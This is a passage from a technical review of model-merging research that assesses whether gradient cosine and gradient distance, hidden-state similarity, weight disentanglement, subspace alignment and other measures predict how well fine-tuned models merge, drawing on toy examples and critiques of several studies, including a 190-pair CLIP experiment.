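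The two-weight example shows this once the penalty is added. The penalty stops the fine-tuned models halfway, at (½, 0) and (0, ½), and task arithmetic with both coefficients equal to 1 gives (½, ½).

| | k = 0 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine at the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Joint model | (½, ½) | (⅙, ⅙) |
| Mismatch for task 1 | (0, 0) | (−⅓, ⅔) |
| Mismatch for task 2 | (0, 0) | (⅔, −⅓) |
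| Joint model minus merged model | (0, 0) | (−⅓, −⅓) |

Large mismatches can cancel out, so they do not always produce a large error. In the one-weight example, both losses have the same curvature, so the two mismatches are equal and opposite, and averaging two copies trained with this penalty gives exactly the joint model from any starting point.

The formula also depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty has strength δ instead of 1, the right-hand side must be divided by δ. With no penalty, each fine-tuned model's own gradient is zero and the joint model's weighted gradients add up to zero. The mismatches then cancel however far the merged model is from the joint one, so their sum no longer gives the error, though the length of each mismatch may still be informative.

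Daheim and colleagues compared gradient mismatch with test error in RoBERTa, a language model. They trained it on film reviews, fine-tuned copies on four other sets of reviews, and merged the copies. They measured mismatch as the difference between the training gradients at a jointly trained model and at the merged model, which differs slightly from the mismatch in the formula. Test error was clearly higher when the mismatch was larger. But the evidence covers only five datasets and two merging methods, so part of the correlation may just reflect that one method was better.

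This measurement explains the error from merging but can't predict it, because it requires the jointly trained model that merging is supposed to replace. To avoid needing that model, Daheim and colleagues approximate the mismatch for task A by H_A(w_J − w_A), the curvature of task A's loss times the difference in weights between the joint model and task A's model, and build a merging rule on that approximation.

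Tao and colleagues also evaluate gradients at a jointly trained model. They take known results on Federated Averaging and obtain a limit on how much higher the average loss can be after merging than after joint training. The limit assumes convex losses, plain averaging and the same number of steps on every task. Two of its terms do not shrink with more fine-tuning:

LD² + (Lζ²D⁴)^(1/3)

L is an upper bound on the curvature, D is the distance from the base model to the joint optimum, and ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the task gradients at that optimum. Constant factors are left out.

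With two equally weighted tasks, the cosine at the joint optimum is always −1 unless both gradients are zero, so only the gradients' length is informative. In the two-weight example without the penalty, that length is 0 for k = 0, 0.71 for k = 1 and 1.13 for k = 4. The limit still describes only the worst case, since at k = 1 averaging gives the joint model exactly even though the gradients are far from zero.

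### Gradients at the fine-tuned models

The theory gives a developer who downloads two fine-tuned models little reason to expect much from comparing each model's gradient on its own task. In the two-weight example without the penalty, as in the one-weight example, both gradients are zero at the end of fine-tuning, whatever the value of k.

Real fine-tuning stops before the gradient reaches zero, and a small batch always gives some gradient. But the true gradient that remains can be much smaller than the noise. Suppose the noise in each gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient and is independent between the two models. Even if the true gradients pointed in the same direction, their measured cosine would average only about 0.01.

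Fine-tuning with a penalty leaves a gradient that is not noise, but its direction may reflect the penalty more than the tasks. Daheim and colleagues' simplest penalty pulls the weights towards the base model, so the own-task gradient at a fine-tuned model is exactly the negative of its task vector. The cosine between two such gradients is therefore the cosine between the task vectors, which can be computed without any data. An ordinary L2 penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so the remaining gradient points along the weights themselves. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually have nearly the same weights, so the cosine would be close to 1 for almost any pair of tasks.

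A different problem with the gradient distance is that it depends on the gradients' lengths, so it may mainly reflect how thoroughly each model was trained. Both problems affect how to interpret Zhou and colleagues' test on 190 pairs of models, which computes gradients at the fine-tuned weights.

One task's gradient at the other task's model is more informative. In the two-weight example, task 2's gradient at model 1 is (k, −1). The first entry, k, shows how strongly training on task 2 would move x back from the value set by training on task 1. The second entry reflects what remains to be learned for task 2.

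## The view that other properties decide what merging costs

Two merges can have identical gradients at the base model and very different results, as the two-weight example shows. Several research groups have looked for the cause in what the base model has already learned about a task, in the fine-tuned models' internal representations, and in the shape of their weight changes. Most of these studies did not measure gradients, so they can't show that gradient similarity fails as a predictor. They offer alternative predictors, some of which take less computation.

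### What the base model already knows

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, define a mergeability score for a single fine-tuned model rather than for a pair. They merge the model with a random set of others, test the result on the model's own task, and average over several such sets.

Their first experiment used PopQA, a set of eight-choice questions about particular people, places and works. Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,107 of 1,931 questions correctly without extra training. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate adapter on the Wikipedia page about the subject, then kept the 639 adapters that corrected the answer. They merged each adapter with 50 others at a time using KNOTS, a method that first expresses all the adapters' changes in a common set of directions. An adapter's score is the share of merges that still gave the right answer.

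The scores did not follow the distribution expected if every adapter had the same chance of surviving, so some adapters merge better than others. The clearest difference was that adapters with higher scores had started with a smaller gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its preferred answer and to the correct one. Scores barely correlated with the size of the weight change (a rank correlation of 0.10) or with its largest singular value, which measures the size of the change in its strongest direction (0.09).

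Rahamim and colleagues show the trend for base knowledge only as averages over groups of adapters with similar scores. They give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how much better a predictor base knowledge is than the weight measures. The trend also appeared in Qwen-2.5-3B, and when they used TIES instead of KNOTS. It disappeared when they merged Qwen's adapters by plain averaging, which they attribute to how few adapters had intermediate scores under that method.

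The second experiment used Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of adapters that specialize the language model Mistral-7B in many tasks. It covered 81 tasks on which the specialized model reached at least 99 percent accuracy, and merged each task's adapter with ten others. Here the score is the merged model's accuracy on the task. Tasks with higher scores were, on average, ones the base model already did well.

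Part of this second result follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 20 to 99 percent on one task and from 80 to 99 percent on another, and merging keeps half of each gain. The merged model then scores 59.5 percent on the first task and 89.5 percent on the second, so the second adapter looks far more mergeable even though both kept the same share of their gains. Normalized accuracy has the same weakness.

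PopQA avoids this problem, because the base model got all the trained questions wrong. But if the base model ranked the right answer just below its wrong one, either a small remnant of the adapter's effect or an unrelated change to the weights may be enough to make the merged model answer correctly. A control merge without the question's own adapter would help distinguish these two causes.

Rahamim and colleagues tested whether partners matter by merging adapters that had a perfect score with groups of low-, middle- and high-scoring partners. Accuracy on the perfect-score adapters' questions stayed nearly constant, while accuracy on the partners' questions rose with the partners' own scores. They conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the adapter itself. However, the perfect-score adapters were chosen because they had survived every earlier merge, which made them the least likely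 to be sensitive to partners. Using adapters with middling scores would have made the test harder.

The score is also less informative about small merges. In merges of only five adapters, accuracy did not follow the order of the scores, and the order emerged only as the number of adapters grew. The peculiarities of any one partner largely average out across 50 random partners but may decide the result when there is only one. Zhou and colleagues argue that mergeability depends on the partner tasks and the merging method, rather than being an intrinsic property.

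If base knowledge matters, it could affect gradient distance without affecting the gradient cosine. A classifier that already assigns high probability to the right answers usually has a small gradient on that task. Gradient distance at the base model could therefore reflect base knowledge of each task even if it contains no information about how compatible two tasks are.

### Distance between hidden states

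Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, attribute the accuracy lost in merging to incompatible representations. They fine-tuned eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families, with up to 14 billion weights, separately on each of eight English tasks from GLUE. For each base model, they merged the eight fine-tuned versions with five methods: averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP, which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. On average, the merged models lost 13 to 66 percent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, depending on the base model and the method.

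The losses were very uneven across tasks. These are some of the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Specialist | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Whether two questions match (QQP) | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 78.9% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 43.7% |

All three tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent on a balanced test. Scores near zero suggest that the merged model answered in the wrong form or systematically reversed its answers. Some of the collapse may therefore come from incorrect output formatting rather than lost knowledge.

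In an analysis of variance, accuracy loss differed significantly between tasks but not between merging methods. Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method. That conclusion is too strong, since DARE lost 63 percent on average with this model and plain averaging lost 17 percent. The analysis also can't show that particular combinations of tasks cause the collapse. All eight specialists were in the same merge, so WNLI may merge badly with any other task.

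A second experiment did vary the combinations. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with five measures. For the hidden-state measure, they take five examples from each task, run every specialist on the pooled set, and compute the average Euclidean distance between two specialists' last-layer outputs. They rescale the distances so that the closest pair has a similarity of 1 and the most distant pair 0. This needs no labels and no gradients. The other measures compare task vectors. The table gives the p-value of each measure's Pearson correlation with the loss, leaving out one measure that also had no significant correlation:

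| Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | SLERP | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Cosine between task vectors | 0.459 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.444 | 0.635 |
| Share of weights with opposite signs | 0.460 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.408 | 0.882 |
| Relative size of the difference | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.085 | 0.834 |

With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of magnitude about 0.6, and 0.006 to about 0.5. The best result for the cosine between task vectors corresponds to about 0.2. Hidden-state similarity is clearly the best of these measures. But a true correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected in a sample this small, so the other rows don't show that weight changes are irrelevant. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a correlation.

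The 28 pairs also come from only eight models. Every pair that includes WNLI or QQP has a hidden-state similarity of at most 0.51, and every other pair has at least 0.54. The correlation may therefore come mostly from two tasks that merge badly with every other task. That would be as consistent with Rahamim and colleagues' view as with the view that particular pairs are incompatible.

The same doubt applies to a test in which they used the measure to choose tasks. In a group of eight adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, the task least similar to the others lost 70.8 percent of its performance under TIES. When they replaced it with more compatible tasks, the worst loss in the group fell to 17.8 percent in one case and 19.1 percent in another. But this removed the failing task from the group, so the worst loss could have fallen even if the other tasks played no part in its failure.

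### The limit on matching every specialist

Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on how closely one merged model can match several specialists. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two specialists' hidden states (the root mean square over inputs). A merged model has only one hidden state for each input, so it can't be close to both of the two specialists that are furthest apart. By the triangle inequality, its mean squared distance from at least one of them is no less than

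Δ²/4

This limit holds for every merging method. The paper expresses it in terms of rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information a code needs to keep its error below a given level. Here, the information is which specialist to imitate for each input. A single merged model doesn't receive this information, so its error can't fall below the limit. Doing better would require supplying it, which takes at most three bits per input for eight specialists.

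They also derive an upper limit. If hidden states have d entries, some average of the models has a mean squared distance of no more than

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

from every specialist. This is close to Δ²/2 for large d. The paper's introduction calls this second figure the minimum achievable distortion, but the proof makes it a ceiling. For two models, the midpoint can reach Δ²/4 exactly.

The ceiling depends on the doubtful assumption that averaging the weights also averages the hidden states. They infer this from linear mode connectivity, the finding that interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned models often keeps the training loss low. But a low loss does not imply that the hidden states are averaged. Some averages must also have a high loss on at least one task, since otherwise there would be no collapse to explain.

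The floor needs no such assumption, but it is weak evidence about accuracy. It measures every specialist on the same inputs, whereas a useful merged model has to match the sentiment specialist only on sentiment examples and the pronoun specialist only on pronoun examples. The two specialists can disagree strongly on inputs that belong to neither task.

### Weight disentanglement

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) starts from this weaker requirement. A network is weight disentangled for two tasks if adding task B's vector never changes its outputs on task A's inputs, and vice versa, while its outputs on all other inputs match the base model's. The task vectors then don't interfere with each other, whatever their scaling coefficients.

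Real networks satisfy this only approximately. To measure the gap, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues find the share of A's images whose predicted class changes when B's vector is added, do the same with the tasks swapped, and sum the two shares. In a small CLIP model, this disentanglement error was low near the base weights and rose when the scaling coefficients exceeded 1.

Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. Copies of a randomly initialized network fine-tuned on eight image tasks reached 48.5 percent accuracy on average, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3. All the copies shared the same starting weights, so a different order of internal units can't explain the failure.

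Another of their experiments bears directly on gradient similarity. They replaced the pretrained network with its first-order approximation at the base weights and added the same eight task vectors, retuning only the scaling coefficient. The approximation has the same outputs and gradients at the base weights as the original. Every comparison of base-model gradients or task vectors therefore gives exactly the same value for both networks, yet merging gave different results:

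| Network | Accuracy after merging | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| First-order approximation | 57.1% | 81.9% |

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the approximation's higher normalized accuracy to its disentanglement error, which was also lower. But its specialists were much weaker before merging, so their accuracy was closer to the base model's 48.4 percent. Dividing the averages suggests that merging kept about 50 percent of the specialists' gain over the base model in the original network but only about 40 percent in the approximation. Fine-tuning the approximation itself, the remedy Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose, gave better results than the original network on both measures in the table.

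Disentanglement error is limited as a predictor because computing it requires the merged model, and a developer with that model and labelled data could just measure the accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that disentanglement describes a good merge without explaining it. Their explanation is that different tasks rely on different internal features, which they prove is sufficient for disentanglement as long as the network's outputs change linearly with its weights.

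Under the same assumption, they show that adding B's task vector leaves A's outputs unchanged exactly when the vector is perpendicular to the gradient of the network's output on each of A's inputs. This condition is stricter than being perpendicular to A's task gradient, which combines the output gradients of many examples. Suppose A has two examples with output gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the network's error is the same on both. The task gradient then points along (1, 0), and a task vector of (0, 1) for B is perpendicular to it. But adding that vector raises one output by 1 and lowers the other by 1.

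With squared error and linear outputs, Moayedikia's expression for the damage to a fully trained task A, ½τ_BᵀH_Aτ_B, equals half the mean squared change in A's outputs. In this example, the damage is ½. It is zero only if B's vector changes none of A's outputs, so in this simple case disentanglement is the same condition as low curvature along the other task's vector.

### Overlap between the main directions

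Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, and suggested that this is why adding them works. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on eight image tasks with CLIP. It measured success on each task as the merged model's gain over the base model divided by the gain of the model fine-tuned on that task alone, which avoids giving credit for what the base model could already do. The cosine between a task's vector and the merged vector showed no clear relation to this ratio.

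They then treated each layer's change as a matrix instead of a long list of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The subspace alignment ratio measures how much of a task's change lies within the main output directions of the merged change:

1. Take the smallest number of the merged matrix's strongest output directions that reproduces it with an error of at most 5 percent of its length.
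2. Project the task's matrix onto those directions.
3. Divide the length of the projection by the length of the task's matrix, and average over layers.

Two changes can have a cosine of 0 and still overlap completely by this measure. For example, suppose one change is a two-by-two matrix with a 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the other is a matrix with a 1 at the top right and zeros elsewhere. No position is nonzero in both, so their cosine is 0. But both affect only the first output, so their output directions are identical.

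The eight tasks had alignment ratios between 0.75 and 0.87, and tasks with higher ratios tended to keep a larger share of the gain after merging (correlation 0.88). The digit and traffic-sign datasets aligned with one another, as did two sets of satellite images, and these tasks did best. Cars, textures and general scenes had no close partners and did worst. This is evidence that a task's partners affect how well it merges, and that overlap can help instead of causing interference. But with only eight tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

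Marczak and colleagues then intervened on the merged matrix, keeping its directions but setting all its singular values to their average so that no direction dominated. With a medium-sized CLIP model, this raised accuracy on the eight tasks from 75.4 to 90.6 percent. As they gradually equalized the singular values, both alignment and accuracy increased.

The rise in accuracy shows that letting a few shared directions dominate makes the merged model less accurate. The rise in alignment is less informative, because the measure changes along with the matrix. When all the singular values are equal, reproducing the matrix to within 5 percent takes at least 99.75 percent of its directions. For a square matrix, that is almost the whole space, so nearly any task would have a ratio close to 1.

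### Combining several signals

If no single property explains merging, a predictor could combine several. Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026), in *SimMerge*, trained a small network to choose between plain averaging, SLERP and TIES for a given pair of language models. Its inputs include:

- how far the two models' predictions differ on a small set of unlabelled examples;
- the cosines between their internal activations and between their attention patterns;
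- the cosine and Euclidean distance between their weights.

None of these is a gradient. The network learned from 240 merges of 7-billion-parameter models, each combining an expert on the target task with a model trained for something else. The tasks were code, mathematics, multilingual questions, and answering questions from retrieved documents. Bolton and colleagues tested the network on 60 new pairs and measured how much of the gap between the weaker model and the expert each merge closed. The network's choices closed 65.0 percent of the gap on average, compared with 41.8 percent for plain averaging, the best single method. They also beat the best fixed method within each of the four domains, so the network had learned more than which method suits which domain.

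This qualifies Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the merging method hardly matters. Among the 240 training merges, averaging was best 96 times, SLERP 88 times and TIES 56 times. When each method is best for many pairs, their average results can be similar even though the choice matters for individual pairs.

The network also worked on models with 111 billion weights. In three-way merges, the methods it chose produced models that performed 7.8 percent below the expert, compared with 12.4 percent for the best fixed method. But this comparison shows how well the signals choose a method for models that a developer has already chosen, and it is weaker evidence about which models to merge. The new pairs could also include models that the network had seen in other pairs. It is unclear whether gradients would have improved the network's choices, though Zhou and colleagues did include them among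 the 28 measures they compared.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M-Loss*, measure the difference between merging models and ensembling them. An ensemble runs all the models and averages their outputs, which usually works better than merging but takes more computation. M-Loss is the gap between the output of a layer or unit with averaged weights and the average of its outputs in the separate models.

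The gap comes from non-linear steps. For example, a unit might multiply its input by a weight and output zero if the result is negative. If the input is 1 and the weight is 1 in one model and −1 in the other, the outputs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The averaged weight is 0, so the merged unit outputs 0. Without the cut-off at zero, the merged unit's output would always equal the average of the two outputs.

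*M-Loss* reports that one batch of 128 unlabelled images was enough to give a stable estimate of its measure. Using the measure to choose which weight changes TIES should discard raised average accuracy on five image datasets outside the training tasks from 57.6 to 63.5 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for ensembling. This supports using M-Loss to improve merging. Testing whether it predicts which models merge well would require comparing it with accuracy across many combinations of models.

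### Why pairs do not determine triples

A group of models can merge badly even if every pair in it merges well, so a developer who checks only pairs can miss the problem. In the two-weight example with k = 1, suppose task 1 needs x to be 1 and two copies of task 2 both need y to be 1. Adding any two of the three task vectors in full raises the loss of each task in the pair by 0.5 above its specialist's loss. Adding all three raises task 1's loss by 2, four times as much, because the two copies of task 2 together move y to 2 and the added loss grows with the square of how far y moves.

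Averaging can fail in the same way, depending on the shape of the loss. For example, three models could be at the corners of a triangle, with low loss along its sides and high loss in the middle. Any average of two models would then have low loss, but the average of all three would have high loss.

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Zheng and Allen-Blanchette studied a set of 24 small image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found that more than 90 percent of the triples in which every pair merged successfully did not merge jointly. Someone with a perfect predictor of pairwise success would have been wrong about most of these triples if they assumed that compatible pairs make a compatible group. This limit applies to both hidden-state distance and gradient cosine.

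They analysed the failures with a Hodge decomposition, which splits numbers attached to the links of a graph into three components. Here the numbers are merge barriers, which measure how much each pair of models loses by merging. The first component comes from a score for each model, the second from loops around individual triangles, and the third, called harmonic, is the remainder. (The first component is called the "gradient", but it is unrelated to the gradient of a loss.) When they matched every network's internal units to those of one central network, the harmonic component made up 25.5 percent of the total sum of squares, and changing the merge weights could not reduce it. Matching the networks along a different set of links cut it to 1.8 percent but raised the barriers by 15 percent overall.

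These networks were all trained on the same images and needed their units matched before merging. Copies fine-tuned from one base model on different tasks may merge better. Zheng and Allen-Blanchette also leave open whether the pattern holds at larger scales.

In *HodgeCover*, Zhong, Zheng and Allen-Blanchette (2026) looked for the same problem in three large language models, the largest with 122 billion weights. Each layer of these models contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for any one word. Merging experts makes the model smaller. The harmonic component made up 29 to 62 percent of the pairwise barriers, depending on the layer.

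That figure is hard to interpret because it depends on which triangles the analysis includes and even on how the experts are numbered. For example, if three experts have pairwise barriers of 2, 1 and 1 and the analysis includes no triangle, the harmonic share is 0 when the largest barrier is between the first and last expert and 22 percent otherwise. A simpler count by Zhong and colleagues does not depend on the numbering. They checked how often merging three experts did at least a fifth more damage than merging the worst of their three pairs, and found such triples throughout all three models.

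## A direct test on 190 pairs of fine-tuned models

Cao, Rahamim, Bolton and their colleagues looked for predictors of merging success without using gradients. Zhou and colleagues merged every pair of 20 fine-tuned image classifiers and tested how well 28 measures, six of them based on gradients, predicted the merged models' accuracy.

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues conclude that "gradient alignment metrics consistently emerge as the most fundamental signals of mergeability". Nearly all of the weight that their predictor puts on gradients goes to gradient distance. The gradient cosine, which compares direction as the word "alignment" suggests, had almost no correlation with merging success.

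### Twenty tasks and 28 measures

The tasks include recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs, satellite images and breeds of pet. Each task has its own fine-tuned copy of CLIP. Zhou and colleagues used two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which cut images into squares 16 and 32 pixels wide. They merged the 190 pairs with plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and task singular vector merging (TSV), and measured the normalized accuracy of the merged models.

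Most pairs lost little accuracy when merged. With ViT-B/16, normalized accuracy averaged 98.2 percent for TSV, 95.9 for plain averaging, 95.6 for DARE, 91.0 for task arithmetic and 84.2 for TIES. Merging pairs leaves much less loss to predict than merging eight tasks.

The 28 measures fall into five groups:

- Six compare gradients. Three are the cosine, dot product and distance between the two models' gradients with respect to the encoder's weights. The other three compare input gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in the image's pixels instead of the weights.
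- Four compare activations, the average outputs of the encoder's last layer.
- Five compare the task vectors as a whole, for example by their cosine.
- Six compare the strongest or weakest directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer.
- Seven, called effective-rank measures, describe how close the two task vectors come to lying along a single line.

Some of the 28 measures overlap. Five of the effective-rank measures are different formulas applied to the same number, the ratio of the two singular values of the matrix formed by the task vectors.

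### Predicting merges with an unseen task

Zhou and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from −1 to 1 and predicted merging success with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × measure 1 + … + w₂₈ × measure 28

They chose the coefficients to maximize the Pearson correlation between this score and normalized accuracy, with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the total size of the coefficients) meant to push unhelpful ones to zero. In each round they set aside one task and its 19 pairs, fitted the coefficients to the other 171 pairs, and computed the correlation on the 19. The table gives averages over 20 rounds, one per task, with and without the six gradient measures:

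| Merging method | ViT-B/16, all measures | ViT-B/16, no gradients | ViT-B/32, all measures | ViT-B/32, no gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.589 | 0.382 | 0.699 | 0.537 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.445 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.522 |
| TSV | 0.627 | 0.532 | 0.692 | 0.511 |
| TIES | 0.463 | 0.365 | 0.543 | 0.492 |
| DARE | 0.596 | 0.441 | 0.684 | 0.519 |
| Average | 0.544 | 0.395 | 0.647 | 0.516 |

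An average correlation of 0.544 explains about 30 percent of the variance, and 0.647 explains about 42 percent. That would be useful to a developer shortlisting partners for a new model. The standard deviation of the correlation between rounds was around 0.16, but with only 19 pairs per round, chance alone would produce about that much variation.

Removing the gradient measures lowered the correlation in all ten comparisons, by an average of 0.149 with ViT-B/16 and 0.131 with ViT-B/32. Removing any other group had a smaller effect. Without the measures of each layer's directions, the correlation fell by 0.045 and 0.014, respectively. Removing the activation measures made almost no difference with ViT-B/16 but reduced it by 0.059 with ViT-B/32. Removing the effective-rank measures improved the predictor slightly. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different figures for what looks like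 the same experiment, including a drop of 0.167 for gradients, but that is still the largest drop.

This is the study's best evidence for the value of gradients. The predictor's coefficients are weaker evidence because they depend on details of the fitting. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation, so the fitting can reduce the L1 penalty, as printed, by shrinking them all together without discarding any measure. Which coefficients reach zero therefore depends partly on when the fitting stops. On average, about 17 of the 28 measures kept a nonzero coefficient.

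A comparison with least squares points to the same sensitivity, since fitting the score by minimizing squared error gave an average correlation of only 0.147 with ViT-B/16. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to least squares having to match the scale of the accuracies as well as their order. But with a constant term, least squares finds the combination with the highest correlation on the fitting data. Their formula has no constant term, so the measures also had to reproduce the average accuracy of about 0.93, which probably explains much of the gap.

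### Cosine and distance on their own

Zhou and colleagues also report how strongly each measure correlates with normalized accuracy by itself, over all 190 pairs. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16:

| Measure | Averaging | DARE | TSV | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder gradients: cosine | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.012 | −0.026 |
| Encoder gradients: dot product | 0.082 | 0.066 | −0.009 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
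| Encoder gradients: distance | −0.257 | −0.246 | −0.111 | −0.099 | −0.061 |
| Input gradients: cosine | −0.020 | −0.022 | −0.032 | −0.035 | −0.029 |
| Input gradients: distance | −0.322 | −0.317 | −0.174 | −0.162 | −0.093 |
| Activations: dot product | 0.450 | 0.447 | 0.572 | 0.094 | −0.083 |
| Task vectors: cosine | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.015 | −0.001 |

The encoder-gradient cosine explains less than 1 percent of the variance for every method. The encoder-gradient distance explains more, though at most 7 percent, and models with more distant gradients merge worse, as expected. The distance between input gradients explains at most 10 percent.

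With 190 independent pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. None of the correlations for the gradient cosines is close to that. The true threshold is higher because the pairs come from only 20 models, and each model appears in 19 pairs.

Activation similarity is the best single predictor for averaging, DARE and TSV. For TSV, the activation dot product alone has a correlation of 0.572, close to the full predictor's 0.627. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one covers all the pairs and the other is an average over groups of 19. Still, a developer using TSV could get much of the full predictor's benefit by running each model on a few images, without computing gradients.

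The combined predictor also gives more weight to gradient distance than to gradient cosine. For ViT-B/16, the six gradient measures make up 31 to 54 percent of the total size of the coefficients, depending on the merging method, and the two distances account for about nine tenths of that share. The average coefficient is 0.001 for the encoder-gradient cosine and between −0.013 and −0.026 for the encoder-gradient distance. Zhou and colleagues write at one point that the encoder-gradient cosine has one of the largest coefficients, but their table contradicts this.

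Noise may explain part of the cosine's poor result. The gradients come from ten images per task, too few to include most of the classes in a task such as SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene. If only a tenth of the variation in the measured cosines reflected real differences between pairs of models, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as about 0.086. The experiment shows that a cosine from ten images per task is of little use, but one from many more images might do better.

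Zhou and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds, and the average correlation barely changed. The seeds changed only the predictor's starting coefficients, so testing the measurement noise would require drawing new images and recomputing the gradients.

### How a weak measure can help a combination

Removing the gradient measures worsens prediction the most, even though they are weak predictors alone. The activation measures are strong predictors alone, but with ViT-B/16, prediction is no worse without them. Both results can occur when measures overlap.

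Suppose merging success is u, and one measure equals u + v, where v is uncorrelated with u and has the same variance. This measure has a correlation of 0.71 with success. A second measure equals v, so its correlation with success is zero. It is still useful, because subtracting it from the first measure removes the irrelevant v and leaves u, a perfect prediction.

In general, if two measures have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and ρ with each other, the best weighted sum of them has a correlation R with the outcome, where

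R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

For TSV, the activation dot product has r₁ = 0.572 and the encoder-gradient distance has r₂ = −0.111. If the two measures were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), combining them would raise the correlation only to 0.58. If ρ were 0.5, it would rise to 0.73, even though the gradient distance's own correlation would still be −0.111.

Conversely, a good measure adds little when another carries much the same information. If two measures each had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other, using both would give a correlation of 0.51, and dropping either one would barely lower it. With ViT-B/16, other measures may make the activations largely redundant in this way.

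Removing the gradient measures makes the predictions worse, so they must add information that the other 22 measures don't contain. This doesn't show that similar gradients make models merge well, because removing a measure that mainly corrects for irrelevant variation in the others would worsen the predictions just as much.

### Distance may mostly measure length

Gradients from small samples are usually close to orthogonal. When two gradients are close to orthogonal, their dot product barely affects the distance between them, which then depends almost entirely on their lengths. This would explain why distance has some predictive power in the table above but cosine has almost none.

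The length of a fine-tuned model's gradient on its own task largely reflects how much error remains. These classifiers use cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that label. This gradient is −0.01 when p is 0.99 and −0.3 when p is 0.7, which is 30 times as large in magnitude.

The 20 models probably differ a lot in this respect. Fine-tuning took one pass through the data for PCAM, a large set of tissue images, and four for Food101, but 82 for pet breeds and 147 for Flowers102. A pass through a small dataset takes fewer steps, so these numbers don't measure the total amount of training. But going over the same images dozens of times usually brings the training error close to zero.

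If three models have gradients at right angles to each other, with lengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, the first two gradients are 0.14 apart and each is about 3 from the third. Sorting pairs by gradient distance would then only separate pairs that include the third model from pairs that don't. If pairs with the third model merged badly, distance would predict merging success without measuring how compatible the two tasks are.

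A plausible reason such a model would merge badly is that it classifies many images correctly by only a small margin, so even a small change to its weights can flip its answers. This would happen with almost any partner.

Zhou and colleagues could test this with the existing measurements, because the sum of the two squared gradient lengths equals the squared distance plus twice the dot product. They could add this sum to the predictor and check whether distance still contributes. If distance no longer contributed, "gradient alignment" would be the wrong term for this result.

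### Which images, and at which weights?

The argument from leftover error depends on each model's gradient coming from its own task's images. Zhou and colleagues describe these images in several ways. In the main text, they are ten random samples per task of "task-specific calibration data". In one appendix, they are the same set used for the activations, which are meant to compare how the models process identical inputs. Another appendix describes running both models on shared validation data, but a table next to that description lists training data as the requirement.

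Zhou and colleagues describe a forward and backward pass through both models, which implies that each gradient is taken at that model's own fine-tuned weights, although they never state this outright.

The gradients depend heavily on whether both models process the same images, as the two-weight example shows. The fine-tuned models are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a gradient of zero on its own task, whatever the value of k (how much moving one task's weight raises the other task's loss). If both models instead process examples from both tasks, each gradient is taken on the sum of the two losses, which gives (k, −1) and (−1, k).

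| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, own-task gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance, gradients on both tasks | 1.41 | 2.83 | 7.07 |
| Cosine, gradients on both tasks | 0 | −1 | −0.47 |
| Summed loss after averaging the models | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With shared examples, the distance rises in step with the loss from averaging, while the cosine falls and then rises again. More generally, suppose that both losses are bowl-shaped and that each model is at the minimum of its own loss. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the summed loss at the two models. Averaging the models then raises the two tasks' losses, compared with the separate models, by a total of

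⅛ (w_A − w_B) · (g_A − g_B)

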